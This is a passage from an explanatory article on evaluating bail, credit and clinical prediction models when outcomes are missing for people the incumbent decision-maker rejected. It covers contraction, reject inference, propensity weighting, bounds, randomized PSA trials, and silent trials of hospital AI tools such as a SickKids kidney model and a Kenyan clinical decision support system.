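Several methods can estimate the missing outcomes, but each relies on an assumption that researchers can't check from the log. Bail is one of the few areas where they can also compare such estimates with what happened after judges received risk scores. Most of the hoped-for benefit did not appear, partly because the estimates assumed that judges would follow the model.

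### Why the log favors strict models

Soon after an arrest, an American judge typically decides whether the defendant can go home until trial. In New York City, the decision depends on whether the judge expects the defendant to miss court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). Judges can also set bail, money the defendant must deposit to be released, but the invented example here includes only release and jail.

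A court runs a new model in shadow mode on 1,000 defendants. The judges release 700 of them, and the model would also release 700, but not the same 700.

| Judge's decision | Model's decision | Defendants | Missed court under the judges | Missed court under the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Release | Jail | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Jail | Release | 100 | 0 | unknown, 0 to 100 |
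| Jail | Jail | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 1,000 | 90 | 60 to 160 |

The log shows that 30 of the 100 people whom the judge released but the model would have detained missed court. The model would have prevented all 30 missed court dates. The log has no such outcomes for the 100 people in the third row, whom the judge detained but the model would have released. The model's decisions would lead to fewer missed court dates than the judges' if fewer than 30 of these people would have missed court after release.

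An evaluator can estimate the unseen outcomes from released defendants with similar records. Suppose 200 of the released defendants had the same charges, ages and criminal histories as the 100 in the third row, and 30 of those 200, or 15%, missed court. At that rate, 15 of the 100 would miss court, bringing the model's total to 75. The model therefore appears to do better than the judges, whose total was 90.

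But the judges may have had a good reason for jailing these people. Suppose defendants with these records miss court 10% of the time if they have a stable home and 50% of the time if they don't, and that housing comes up at the hearing but isn't in the data. If 25 of the 200 released people and 75 of the 100 jailed people had no stable home, the released group would miss court 15% of the time, as recorded in the log, but the jailed group would have missed it 40% of the time. The model's true total would then be 100, worse than the judges'. The log would be the same if the judges had jailed people for no good reason.

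### Contraction: starting with the most lenient judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which tests the model only when it is stricter than a judge. It relies on some judges releasing far more people than others.

Suppose lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants and stricter ones release 800. A researcher uses the model to rank the lenient judges' 900 released defendants by estimated risk, then imagines jailing the riskiest 100. All 900 have known outcomes, so the researcher can count the missed court dates this would have prevented. The researcher can then compare the remaining 800 with the 800 whom the stricter judges released.

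| Who decides | Released per 1,000 | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 126 |
| Stricter judges | 800 | 104 |
| Lenient judges, with the model then jailing 100 more | 800 | 81 |

In this invented case, the stricter judges' extra jailing prevents 22 missed court dates and the model's prevents 45.

The comparison is fair only if both groups of judges see similar defendants. That is plausible where judges get cases by rota, but not where senior judges take the serious crimes. The comparison also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting warning signs missing from the data. If they are better, their skill makes the model look better than it is, because they had already jailed the 100 most worrying people before the model ranked anyone. So contraction tests a lenient judge and a model together, and it can't show what would happen if a court released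 more people than its most lenient judges do.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the method to records of 758,027 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013. They found that the stricter judges had not simply jailed the next-riskiest people. Using the algorithm's ranking, those judges could have achieved the same reduction in missed court dates by jailing only 48.2% as many extra people, or a 75.8% larger reduction by jailing the same number. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

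The study is better known for its larger claims that an algorithm could cut crime (here mainly missing court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These figures come from a simulation that reranks everyone, including people whom the judges jailed, and estimates the jailed people's outcomes from those of released people with similar records. The contraction results make the simulation more believable but can't confirm it, because contraction never releases anyone whom a judge jailed.

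Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release each defendant, regardless of what the defendant later did. Jailing the defendants it rated most likely to be jailed gave better results than the judges' own decisions. The model used only the records, so it should have done worse than the judges if they had been making good use of other details, such as a defendant's manner in court. A likely explanation is that judges are inconsistent, and that the model removes the inconsistency by averaging over many decisions.

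Judges may have been pursuing other aims, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. They could not rule out aims they had no data on, and one such aim mattered in Virginia.

### Rejected borrowers

Lenders have worked on the same problem for decades. In a practice called reject inference, they estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, so that they can train a new credit model on those applicants too.

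One method gives more weight to approved borrowers who most resemble rejected applicants. Another, called parceling, sorts rejected applicants into bands by credit score and assigns each band a default rate. Suppose 8% of approved borrowers in a band defaulted, and the lender rejected 1,000 applicants in the same band. Parceling at the same rate adds 80 assumed defaults to the data. Many lenders suspect that rejected applicants are worse than their scores suggest, so they multiply the rate by, say, 1.5 and add 120 instead. The multiplier is a judgment that data on approved loans can't correct, and a model trained on these assumed defaults will partly learn the lender's own guess.

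Credit bureau records are better evidence, because some rejected applicants get a similar loan elsewhere. But the other lender may have asked for a higher interest rate or a guarantor, and applicants whom every lender turned down are still missing.

The most reliable way to learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid is to approve a few of them at random. Suppose a lender's old model rejects 20,000 applicants a year, and the lender approves a random 2% of them anyway, which makes 400 loans. It loses $3,000 on each default and earns $400 on each repaid loan. If 80 of the 400 borrowers default, the lender loses $240,000 and earns $128,000, so the experiment costs $112,000. The lender can now estimate that about 20% of rejected applicants would default, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 24%. That range is above the break-even default rate of about 11.8%, so the old model's rejections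 were correct on average.

The lender wants to know about a smaller group, the applicants whom the new model would have approved. Say there are 100 of them among the 400, and 8 default. Their estimated default rate is 8%, which would be profitable, but the interval runs from about 3% to 13%, which includes the break-even rate. The lender needs more random loans or another year. Even then, applicants may behave differently once the lender starts using the new model.

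Courts can't easily copy this. Randomly releasing people a judge considered dangerous would put the public at risk, and jailing people at random would be indefensible.

### Reweighting the decisions the incumbent did make

If the incumbent's decisions already contain some randomness, a lender can use it without running an experiment. The method, inverse-propensity weighting, keeps the cases in which the incumbent happened to do what the candidate would have done, and gives more weight to those where this was unlikely. With the notation from the insurance example and n cases in total:

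estimated average Y(a₁) = (1 ÷ n) × sum of Y ÷ p(x) over the cases where a₀ = a₁

Here p(x) is the propensity, the probability that the incumbent takes the candidate's action in a case with inputs x. If the incumbent approves a certain kind of applicant a quarter of the time, each approved applicant of that kind counts as four. Li, Chu and colleagues used a special case of this method at Yahoo when they replayed randomly chosen news articles, because every visit had the same propensity.

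Suppose the candidate would approve all of the following 1,000 applicants.

| Credit score | Applicants | Incumbent's chance of approving | Approved | Defaults | Estimated defaults if all are approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 90% | 540 | 27 | 27 ÷ 0.9 = 30 |
| Middle | 400 | 25% | 100 | 20 | 20 ÷ 0.25 = 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 640 | 47 | 110 |

Of the 640 approved borrowers, 47 (7.3%) defaulted. The weighted estimate for the candidate is higher, at 11%, because the candidate would approve many more people with middling scores.

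Suppose the candidate would also approve 200 applicants with low scores, whom the incumbent never approves. Their propensity is zero, so there are no outcomes to weight. A careless program would leave the sum at 110 and divide by 1,200, as if none of the 200 would default. Adding the riskiest applicants would then lower the estimated default rate from 11% to 9.2% and make the candidate look safer.

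Reweighting requires overlap, also called positivity, which means that every action the candidate would take must have some chance of occurring under the incumbent. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this condition rarely holds under selective labels, because people whom any expert would easily classify as too risky never appear in the data. When the incumbent is a fixed set of rules, the probability that it takes the candidate's action is 0 in every case where the two disagree. Reweighting therefore can't settle any of those disagreements.

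Very small propensities are nearly as bad as zero propensities. If the incumbent approves 1% of a group of 400 applicants, the estimated number of defaults for the whole group depends on about four loans. Each loan is weighted by 100, so a single default changes the estimate by 100.

The method also assumes that the incumbent's choice was as good as random once we know x. A lender that used a random number generator knows this is true. For human decisions it is usually doubtful, as the housing example showed, but a trial in four Utah counties came closer than most to meeting the assumption. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain that judges there make the first bail decision from an online file, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the same material, including the arresting officer's written statement, so there was little a judge could have known that they did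 not.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Where neither overlap nor full information holds, evaluators can justify only a range. For the 1,200 loan applicants, the candidate's default rate lies between 9.2% (if none of the 200 low scorers default) and 25.8% (if all of them do). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives ranges when a judge may have seen more than the data contain, and single estimates only if there is overlap and outcomes are missing at random given the data.

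*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops ways to narrow such a range by assuming a limit on how much the people whose outcomes are unseen differ from those whose outcomes are seen. In the bail example, 15% of released people with the same records as the disputed 100 missed court. If the jailed people were between one and three times as risky, between 15 and 45 of them would have missed court. The model's total would then be between 75 and 105, compared with 90 for the judges.

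That is still inconclusive, but we can calculate how different the groups would have to be for the judges to do better. The jailed people would have to be more than twice as risky as released people with the same records. A court can discuss whether that is plausible, and people who have sat through the hearings may have useful opinions about it. If the court saw only a single estimate of 75, it would not know that the comparison depends on this question.

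The economist Ashesh Rambachan used similar reasoning to test judges. The test looks for decisions that accurate predictions couldn't explain, even under generous assumptions about a judge's private information. Courthouse News reports that, by this test, at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The other judges aren't necessarily accurate, since the data may be too weak to reveal their mistakes.

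### What judges did with the scores

All these methods compare judges with a model that makes the decisions itself. American courts have instead given judges a model's score and let them decide. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe the hope that scores would make decisions more uniform and reserve jail for the riskiest people, but warn that the effect depends on how judges use the scores.

Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to a 2018 study by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. By the start of 2016 more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. An evaluation after six months would have made the policy look successful because it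 would have missed this decline.

Some of the effect in Kentucky may have come from the recommendation that accompanied the score rather than from the information in the score. Albright (2024) compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation along with the score. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 50% more common. Albright suggests that the recommendation shields judges from blame, because they can point to the official advice if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Judges don't see the recommendation in a shadow trial, so it can't shield them there.

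Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. They detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges also used the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper found that judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, who get high scores because they reoffend often. The judges probably considered them less to blame. Someone comparing judges with a model would count this leniency as a prediction error, although the judges may have predicted reoffending well and been lenient on other grounds. The estimates from New York could be too optimistic for the same reason.

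*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### A trial with a silent half

The best evidence comes from randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. It scores defendants on nine facts about their age and criminal history, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers from Harvard and elsewhere gave the court the PSA in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. A human still decided every case, so the trial avoided the objection to releasing or jailing people at random.

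The researchers could also calculate the recommendation for the other half of the cases without showing it to the court. That half was in effect a shadow trial, and the half where the court saw the scores shows what the shadow trial failed to predict. The Utah trial had the same design, with 9,855 cases. The table compares the two halves, using data on the first 1,891 Dane County cases from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

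| Share released without cash bail | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Judges without the score | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Recommended by the hidden score | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Judges who saw the score | 74.4% | 23.6% |

Suppose each court had only calculated the scores without showing them to judges, and had assumed that judges would follow them once they saw them. Dane County would have expected releases without bail to fall by 11 percentage points, but they barely changed. The Utah courts would have expected them to rise by 48 points, but they rose by about 5. The forecasts would have predicted harsher decisions in Dane County and more lenient ones in Utah, but judges in both places mostly decided cases as they had before.

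Although Dane County's total was stable, some decisions shifted. Judges went against the recommendation in 30% of cases when they could not see it and in about 24% when they could. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 58% avoided cash bail when the score was hidden and 45% when it was visible, according to the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had also found hints that the score made judges more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

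None of this measurably changed outcomes for the defendants or the public. New crime occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness showed no significant difference either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to have little effect, since only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay. Because judges were also reluctant to follow the score, any effect of showing it to them would be very small. If seeing the score changes the decision in 6% of cases, and 5% of those defendants respond to bail, behavior changes in about 3 cases in 1,000. A trial would need hundreds of thousands of cases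 to detect that.

The second explanation is also a problem for any estimate that treats the decision as a choice between release and jail. Someone in jail can't miss court, but many people who are ordered to pay bail pay it and go home.

### Were the judges right to override?

A judge who ignores a score may know something important or may just be stubborn. To find out which is more common, Ben-Michael and colleagues again had to deal with selective labels, because nobody knows how people who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Randomization solves part of the problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each half, M, would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If judges release 560 of these people without the score and 570 with it, they issue M − 560 unnecessary bail orders in one half and M − 570 in the other. The difference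 is 10 whatever the value of M, so the score has prevented 10 unnecessary orders.

By this method, the real judges' decisions were no more accurate with the PSA than without it. No group in the trial had the PSA deciding alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate bounds on how it would have performed. These were narrow enough to show that it would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges did. Its advantage in preventing misconduct, if any, was too small to detect. With violent crime as the outcome, the judges did better than the PSA alone even if an unnecessary bail order is only 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release. For missed court dates, the judges could be shown to do better only if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad, because the data were inconclusive below that.

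This study and the New York one tested different things, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model from a very large set of local records and compared it with judges at the same release rate. The PSA is a simple national score. Dane County's formula for using it recommended bail in 36.5% of cases, while judges deciding without it imposed bail in 25.2%. Some of the formula's unnecessary bail recommendations therefore came from a strict threshold, which the county could have changed, rather than from a poor ranking of defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3, which was again harsher than the judges. Much stronger models exist now, so that result is mostly of historical interest.

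When the candidate only advises, the action that takes effect after launch is a₂, which a person chooses after seeing the candidate's recommendation, a₁. This action is distinct from both a₁ and the incumbent's a₀, and it doesn't exist until the person sees the advice. Even with a log of every counterfactual outcome, the court would still have to guess how often a₂ follows a₁, in which cases, and for how many years.

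Showing the score in a random half of cases measures a₂ directly and can also help identify when the score is worth showing. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best simple rule for when to show the PSA in Dane County. The rule they found shows it only when a defendant has high scores for both missing court and new crime, and a warning flag for violence, which excludes the vast majority of cases. Compared with never showing the score, this rule would prevent about one wrong decision in every 100 cases.

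## Hospitals: silent trials of clinical AI

Most clinical AI advises a doctor or nurse who makes the final decision, so hospitals have the same trouble the courts in Wisconsin and Utah had predicting what people will do with the advice. In medicine, a correct warning can also look like a mistake, because the predicted illness never develops if a doctor acts on the warning and the treatment works.

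A silent trial is the hospital version of a shadow trial. Researchers hide the model's output from staff until they have compared its predictions with what happened to the patients. Silent trials are very good for finding technical faults. At a children's hospital in Toronto, one revealed that a model could no longer tell one kidney from another because the image files had a different format. But a tool in Kenyan clinics gave mostly sound advice and still did not measurably improve patients' health once clinicians could see it.

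### What silent trials measure

A test on old records uses complete files, but on a live ward, the blood result a model needs may not be back from the laboratory, or the doctor's note may be half written. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that a silent trial can show whether inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the tool impractical. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add that hospitals can use silent trials to choose the risk score that should trigger an alert and to check whether the tool is fair to local patients.

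Most published trials have a narrower focus. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (corresponding author Lana Tikhomirov, Adelaide University) searched three databases for articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 891, of which 75 met its criteria. Nearly all of those 75 reported technical measures such as precision, recall and the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

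Far fewer articles reported checking the model's output against on-site clinicians' findings, and some checks were much more thorough than others. The articles also included relatively little about how staff would use the tool. Even with the alerts hidden, researchers can count how many each nurse would get in a shift, or ask nurses to try the interface with invented patients.

*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a trial at Singapore General Hospital in which five nurses and five junior doctors tested a chatbot that advises on preparing patients for surgery. They made each decision as usual, then asked the chatbot their question and recorded whether its answer matched. The trial therefore used real questions from real users without affecting care. But someone who already knows the answer may word the question differently from someone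 who needs help.

The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI) is an international group that wants hospitals to test more than an AI tool's accuracy. It prefers the term "translational trial". Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* lists what such a trial should cover, including how people work with the tool, whether it fits the hospital's other systems, what it costs, and whether it is legal and acceptable to the public. The group plans to write guidance through an international consensus process. In February 2026, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reported that hospitals still had no clear guidelines for silent trials.

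### Consent and missed diagnoses

Patients in a silent trial often don't know they are in one. The Singapore hospital classified its trial as a quality assessment that did not need ethics approval. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service that used anonymized data and that local governance teams could approve as a service evaluation. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent trials in the United States typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but the ethics board must formally decide whether the software is a medical device, a classification that would bring more oversight.

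The main argument for not asking patients for consent is that a silent trial doesn't change their care. Asking can also distort the results. Someone with a severe infection may be too confused to consent, so a trial limited to people who agreed would leave out many of the sickest patients. But the hospital is using private records for a purpose the patients did not choose, and may be sharing them with a company. Asking is also practical in some settings. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients refused to join a live trial in Kenya.

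Researchers face a difficult choice when the hidden model finds something the doctors missed, such as a tumor that a radiologist overlooked. Alerting the doctor would end the silent trial for that patient, but waiting until the whole trial is over could give the tumor time to spread. If the data are fully anonymized, researchers can't trace the patient. A hospital could ask a clinician outside the trial to review the most urgent disagreements between the model and the doctors every day, but it needs to decide this before the trial starts and keep a way to identify patients.

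### SickKids: a kidney model that flagged everyone

Some babies have hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. It often goes away without treatment, but some babies need surgery. Doctors usually monitor the kidneys with ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may add tests that involve needles, catheters and radiation. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, known as SickKids, built a model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery.

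*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports how a model that analyses kidney scans performed on new patients. The original data contained 1,643 scans from 294 patients, and the model did well on a random fifth of them. In the first silent trial, from August to December 2020, a separate team ran the model on 523 clinic scans from 150 patients without telling the doctors the results.

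| Test | AUC | Share of surgical cases flagged | Share of other cases correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after the repair | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The model flagged every kidney in the first silent trial. If doctors had been relying on it, its results would have indicated surgery for every baby in the clinic.

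The researchers traced the poor performance mainly to the image file format. The original scans were JPEGs, which discard some fine detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. Saving the new scans as JPEGs and reloading them raised the AUC to 0.85. Putting both sets through the same cropping and adjustment did not help. The researchers also considered differences between the patients. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, and the right kidney accounted for 42% of the surgical cases, up from 36%. Adding the baby's age and the side of the kidney to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51.

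The random fifth of the original scans could not have revealed this fault because those files were JPEGs too. A backtest of any size has the same weakness if it uses stored data from the same source.

The researchers had used the first silent trial to work out how to repair the model, so that trial was no longer an independent test of the repaired version. They retrained the model on both sets of scans and then ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans. The AUC of 0.91 in the second trial is good evidence that the repair worked.

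The AUC makes the model look more useful than it was. In the second trial, 75 scans were of kidneys that needed surgery and 636 were of kidneys that didn't. At the rates in the table, the model flagged about 73 of the 75 but also about 293 of the others, so only about one flag in five was correct. Kwong and colleagues had set a low threshold because they considered a missed obstruction worse than a false alarm. A doctor couldn't decide to operate from a flag alone. The tool would be more useful for deciding which babies could safely skip an invasive test.

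Kwong and colleagues also checked the model's performance by sex, type of ultrasound machine and postal code. The model caught at least 95% of surgical cases in every group that had any, but some groups were too small for this to be reassuring. Only six of the surgical scans came from girls. The model flagged them all, but a model that misses 39% of such cases would have a 5% chance of flagging all six.

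The researchers also surveyed families, and 68% of the 44 who responded supported using AI in their child's care. The others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The researchers used these answers to decide what to explain to families.

The model defined a kidney as obstructed if surgeons had operated on it, so it learned to predict surgeons' decisions, which also depend on habit and on what parents want. No silent trial could fix this weakness. After an operation, nobody can learn whether the kidney would have recovered without it, just as nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If surgeons could see the model's score, a high score might persuade them to operate, and the operation would then count as a correct prediction.

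### A language model that reads emergency notes

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within days. The University of California San Diego already had a model, COMPOSER, that uses vital signs and laboratory results to estimate every hour whether an emergency patient is about to develop sepsis. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added to COMPOSER a language model that reads clinical notes.

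A COMPOSER score above 0.75 triggers an alert directly. Scores between 0.5 and 0.75 often produce false alarms, so the language model searches the notes for signs such as fever or low blood pressure. A calculator then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it. For scores in this range, the system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection.

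The researchers ran the system silently in two emergency departments from 1 May 2024 and analyzed 754 visits over six weeks, under a waiver of patient consent. The trial tested almost the whole process. The system wrote its scores into the hospital's records and triggered the alerts, but nurses couldn't see them.

| | Old records | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 72.1% | 70.8% |
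| Share of alerts that were correct | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| Share correct with COMPOSER alone | 22.6% | 25.1% |

The similar results are encouraging, because unfinished notes could easily have confused the language model. But two features of the analysis make the tool look better than it would to a nurse. First, the study included only patients whose COMPOSER score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, which leaves out any sepsis cases that never reached that level. Second, an alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first. A nurse would have to deal with a false alert even if sepsis was ranked third.

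Two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that in 31 cases there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection when the alert went off. Those alerts might have helped the patients, even though they counted as errors in the trial.

### When a useful alert looks like a false alarm

Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert during a silent trial and 58 of them develop sepsis. After launch, another 100 similar patients trigger an alert, doctors give antibiotics early, and this prevents 20 cases. Only 38 of the 100 develop sepsis, so the share of alerts counted as correct falls from 58% to 38%. A manager who looked only at that share might switch off a tool that was helping patients.

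The share of alerts counted as correct can also rise without the alerts becoming more accurate. In San Diego, the definition of sepsis required signs of organ damage together with a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. A doctor who orders the culture and antibiotics because of an alert therefore supplies part of the evidence for counting that alert as correct.

A hospital can separate these effects with the design of the Dane County bail trial, showing alerts for only a random half of patients. The system must still run silently on the other half to identify the patients who would have triggered an alert. If 58 of every 100 flagged patients develop sepsis when the alert is hidden and 38 do when it is visible, the alerts prevented about 20 cases per 100. The hospital would need to count sepsis in a way that doesn't depend on what the doctors ordered.

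Treatment also affects the data used to build models. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most prediction models are built from records that include patients who had already received the treatment in question. If the San Diego hospitals retrained their model a year after launch, the new data would include many patients with worrying signs who stayed well because an alert had led to early treatment. The retrained model could learn that those signs are harmless and stop sending the alerts.

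### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can also cause harm and appear to get more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts from the tumor's growth rate whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped.

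The numbers in this table are invented.

| Tumor growth | Patients | Alive at six months if all get radiotherapy | Alive at six months if the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 80 |

To calculate the AUC, we pair every survivor with every patient who died. A pair is in the right order, and counts as 1, if the survivor had the slow tumor and the other patient had the fast one. If both had the same kind, the pair is a tie and counts as a half. Before the change there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. Of these, 60 × 60 = 3,600 are in the right order and 4,800 are ties, so the AUC is (3,600 + 2,400) ÷ 10,000 = 0.60. Afterward there are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs, with 4,800 in the right order and 4,000 ties, so the AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) ÷ 9,600 = 0.71.

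Twenty more people have died within six months, and the model's AUC has gone up. A silent trial would not have shown this harm in advance, because it would have measured survival while everyone was receiving radiotherapy, and its AUC of 0.60 would have been correct.

The reverse happens with a helpful model. Suppose that without preventive medicine, 30 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have a heart attack, which gives an AUC of 0.66. Doctors then use the model to treat the high-risk group, whose heart attacks fall to 10. Both groups now have the same rate, so the AUC drops to 0.5, the same as random guessing.

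Checking calibration, or whether events happen as often as the model predicts, would reveal that something had changed. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors will survive, and only 20% do. But the heart model would fail the same check, because it predicts 30 heart attacks and only 10 occur. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after launch only if it has not changed anyone's treatment or the changes had no effect on outcomes, which means it has not helped anyone.

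Their proofs cover simple situations, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or nobody and the model sorts patients into two groups. Real treatment policies are more mixed, so a hospital usually can't tell from the AUC alone whether a model is helping. They recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares patient outcomes with and without it. They also say American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring AI after launch focuses too much on predictive accuracy.

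### Alerts that clinicians ignore

A clinical tool can't help if staff ignore it. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, learned this with AI Consult, a program that checks a clinician's notes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the program used OpenAI's GPT-4o to give each step of the visit a color. Green meant no concerns, yellow offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore, and red opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

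From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. It ran in shadow mode for the other half, so Penda knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. Penda then compared how often visits in each group ended with a red problem still unresolved.

In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than those who couldn't. Penda's reviewers found the red alerts generally good, so bad advice was not the main problem. Penda responded with coaching, support from colleagues who used the tool well, and figures showing clinicians how they compared with others. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts then fell substantially. A hospital that installs the same software without these measures may get much less from it.

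Some of the obstacles involved timing. In an early design, advice arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, when changing it was awkward. Some clinicians wrote their notes only after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Others waited after each step in case an alert was coming, so Penda added a green check mark to show they could go on. A log of hidden alerts would not have shown these problems.

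In live use, responses also became too slow to be useful when many clinicians worked at once, and Penda had to rewrite the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. Shadow mode may have added to the delay, because it made the same calls to the language model for clinicians who never saw the answers. A full-scale silent trial before launch could have found the problem if someone had measured response times.

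The number of alerts affects how seriously people take them. Early versions of AI Consult raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories, and Penda relaxed the threshold even though the alerts were not unreasonable. In San Diego, the silent trial recorded 0.0086 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.034 for COMPOSER alone. In a 20-bed unit, that is about 4 a day instead of 16. If each takes a nurse ten minutes, the language model would save about two hours a day. But the trial can't show whether nurses who get 16 false alarms a day still read the next alert carefully. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes a similar point about laboratories, where a silent trial can suggest, but not directly establish, that a tool would save time.

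### The same tool, silent and live

Few clinical tools have both silent and live results, and nobody appears to have counted them. Live evidence of any kind is scarce. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorized in the United States. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found 86 randomized trials across many countries, 70 of which reported a positive main result. The success rate for clinical AI in general is probably lower, because researchers tend to run trials of their most promising tools and journals are more likely to publish successes.

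AI Consult is one of the few tools with both. After the first rollout, Agweyu and colleagues ran a separate randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinicians and 9,347 patients in the main analysis. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% clearly so. An earlier audit of 99 responses from the first version had found none that were unsafe, but if 1.1% of responses were unsafe, a sample of that size would include none of them about a third of the time.

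A silent trial could have produced the 92% figure, which would have suggested that the tool would make a large difference. In live use, clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged the clinician's decision to follow or reject the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool's failure rate was higher before adjustment and lower after it, probably because patients were spread unevenly between the two groups. The busiest clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the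 tool and 401 without it.

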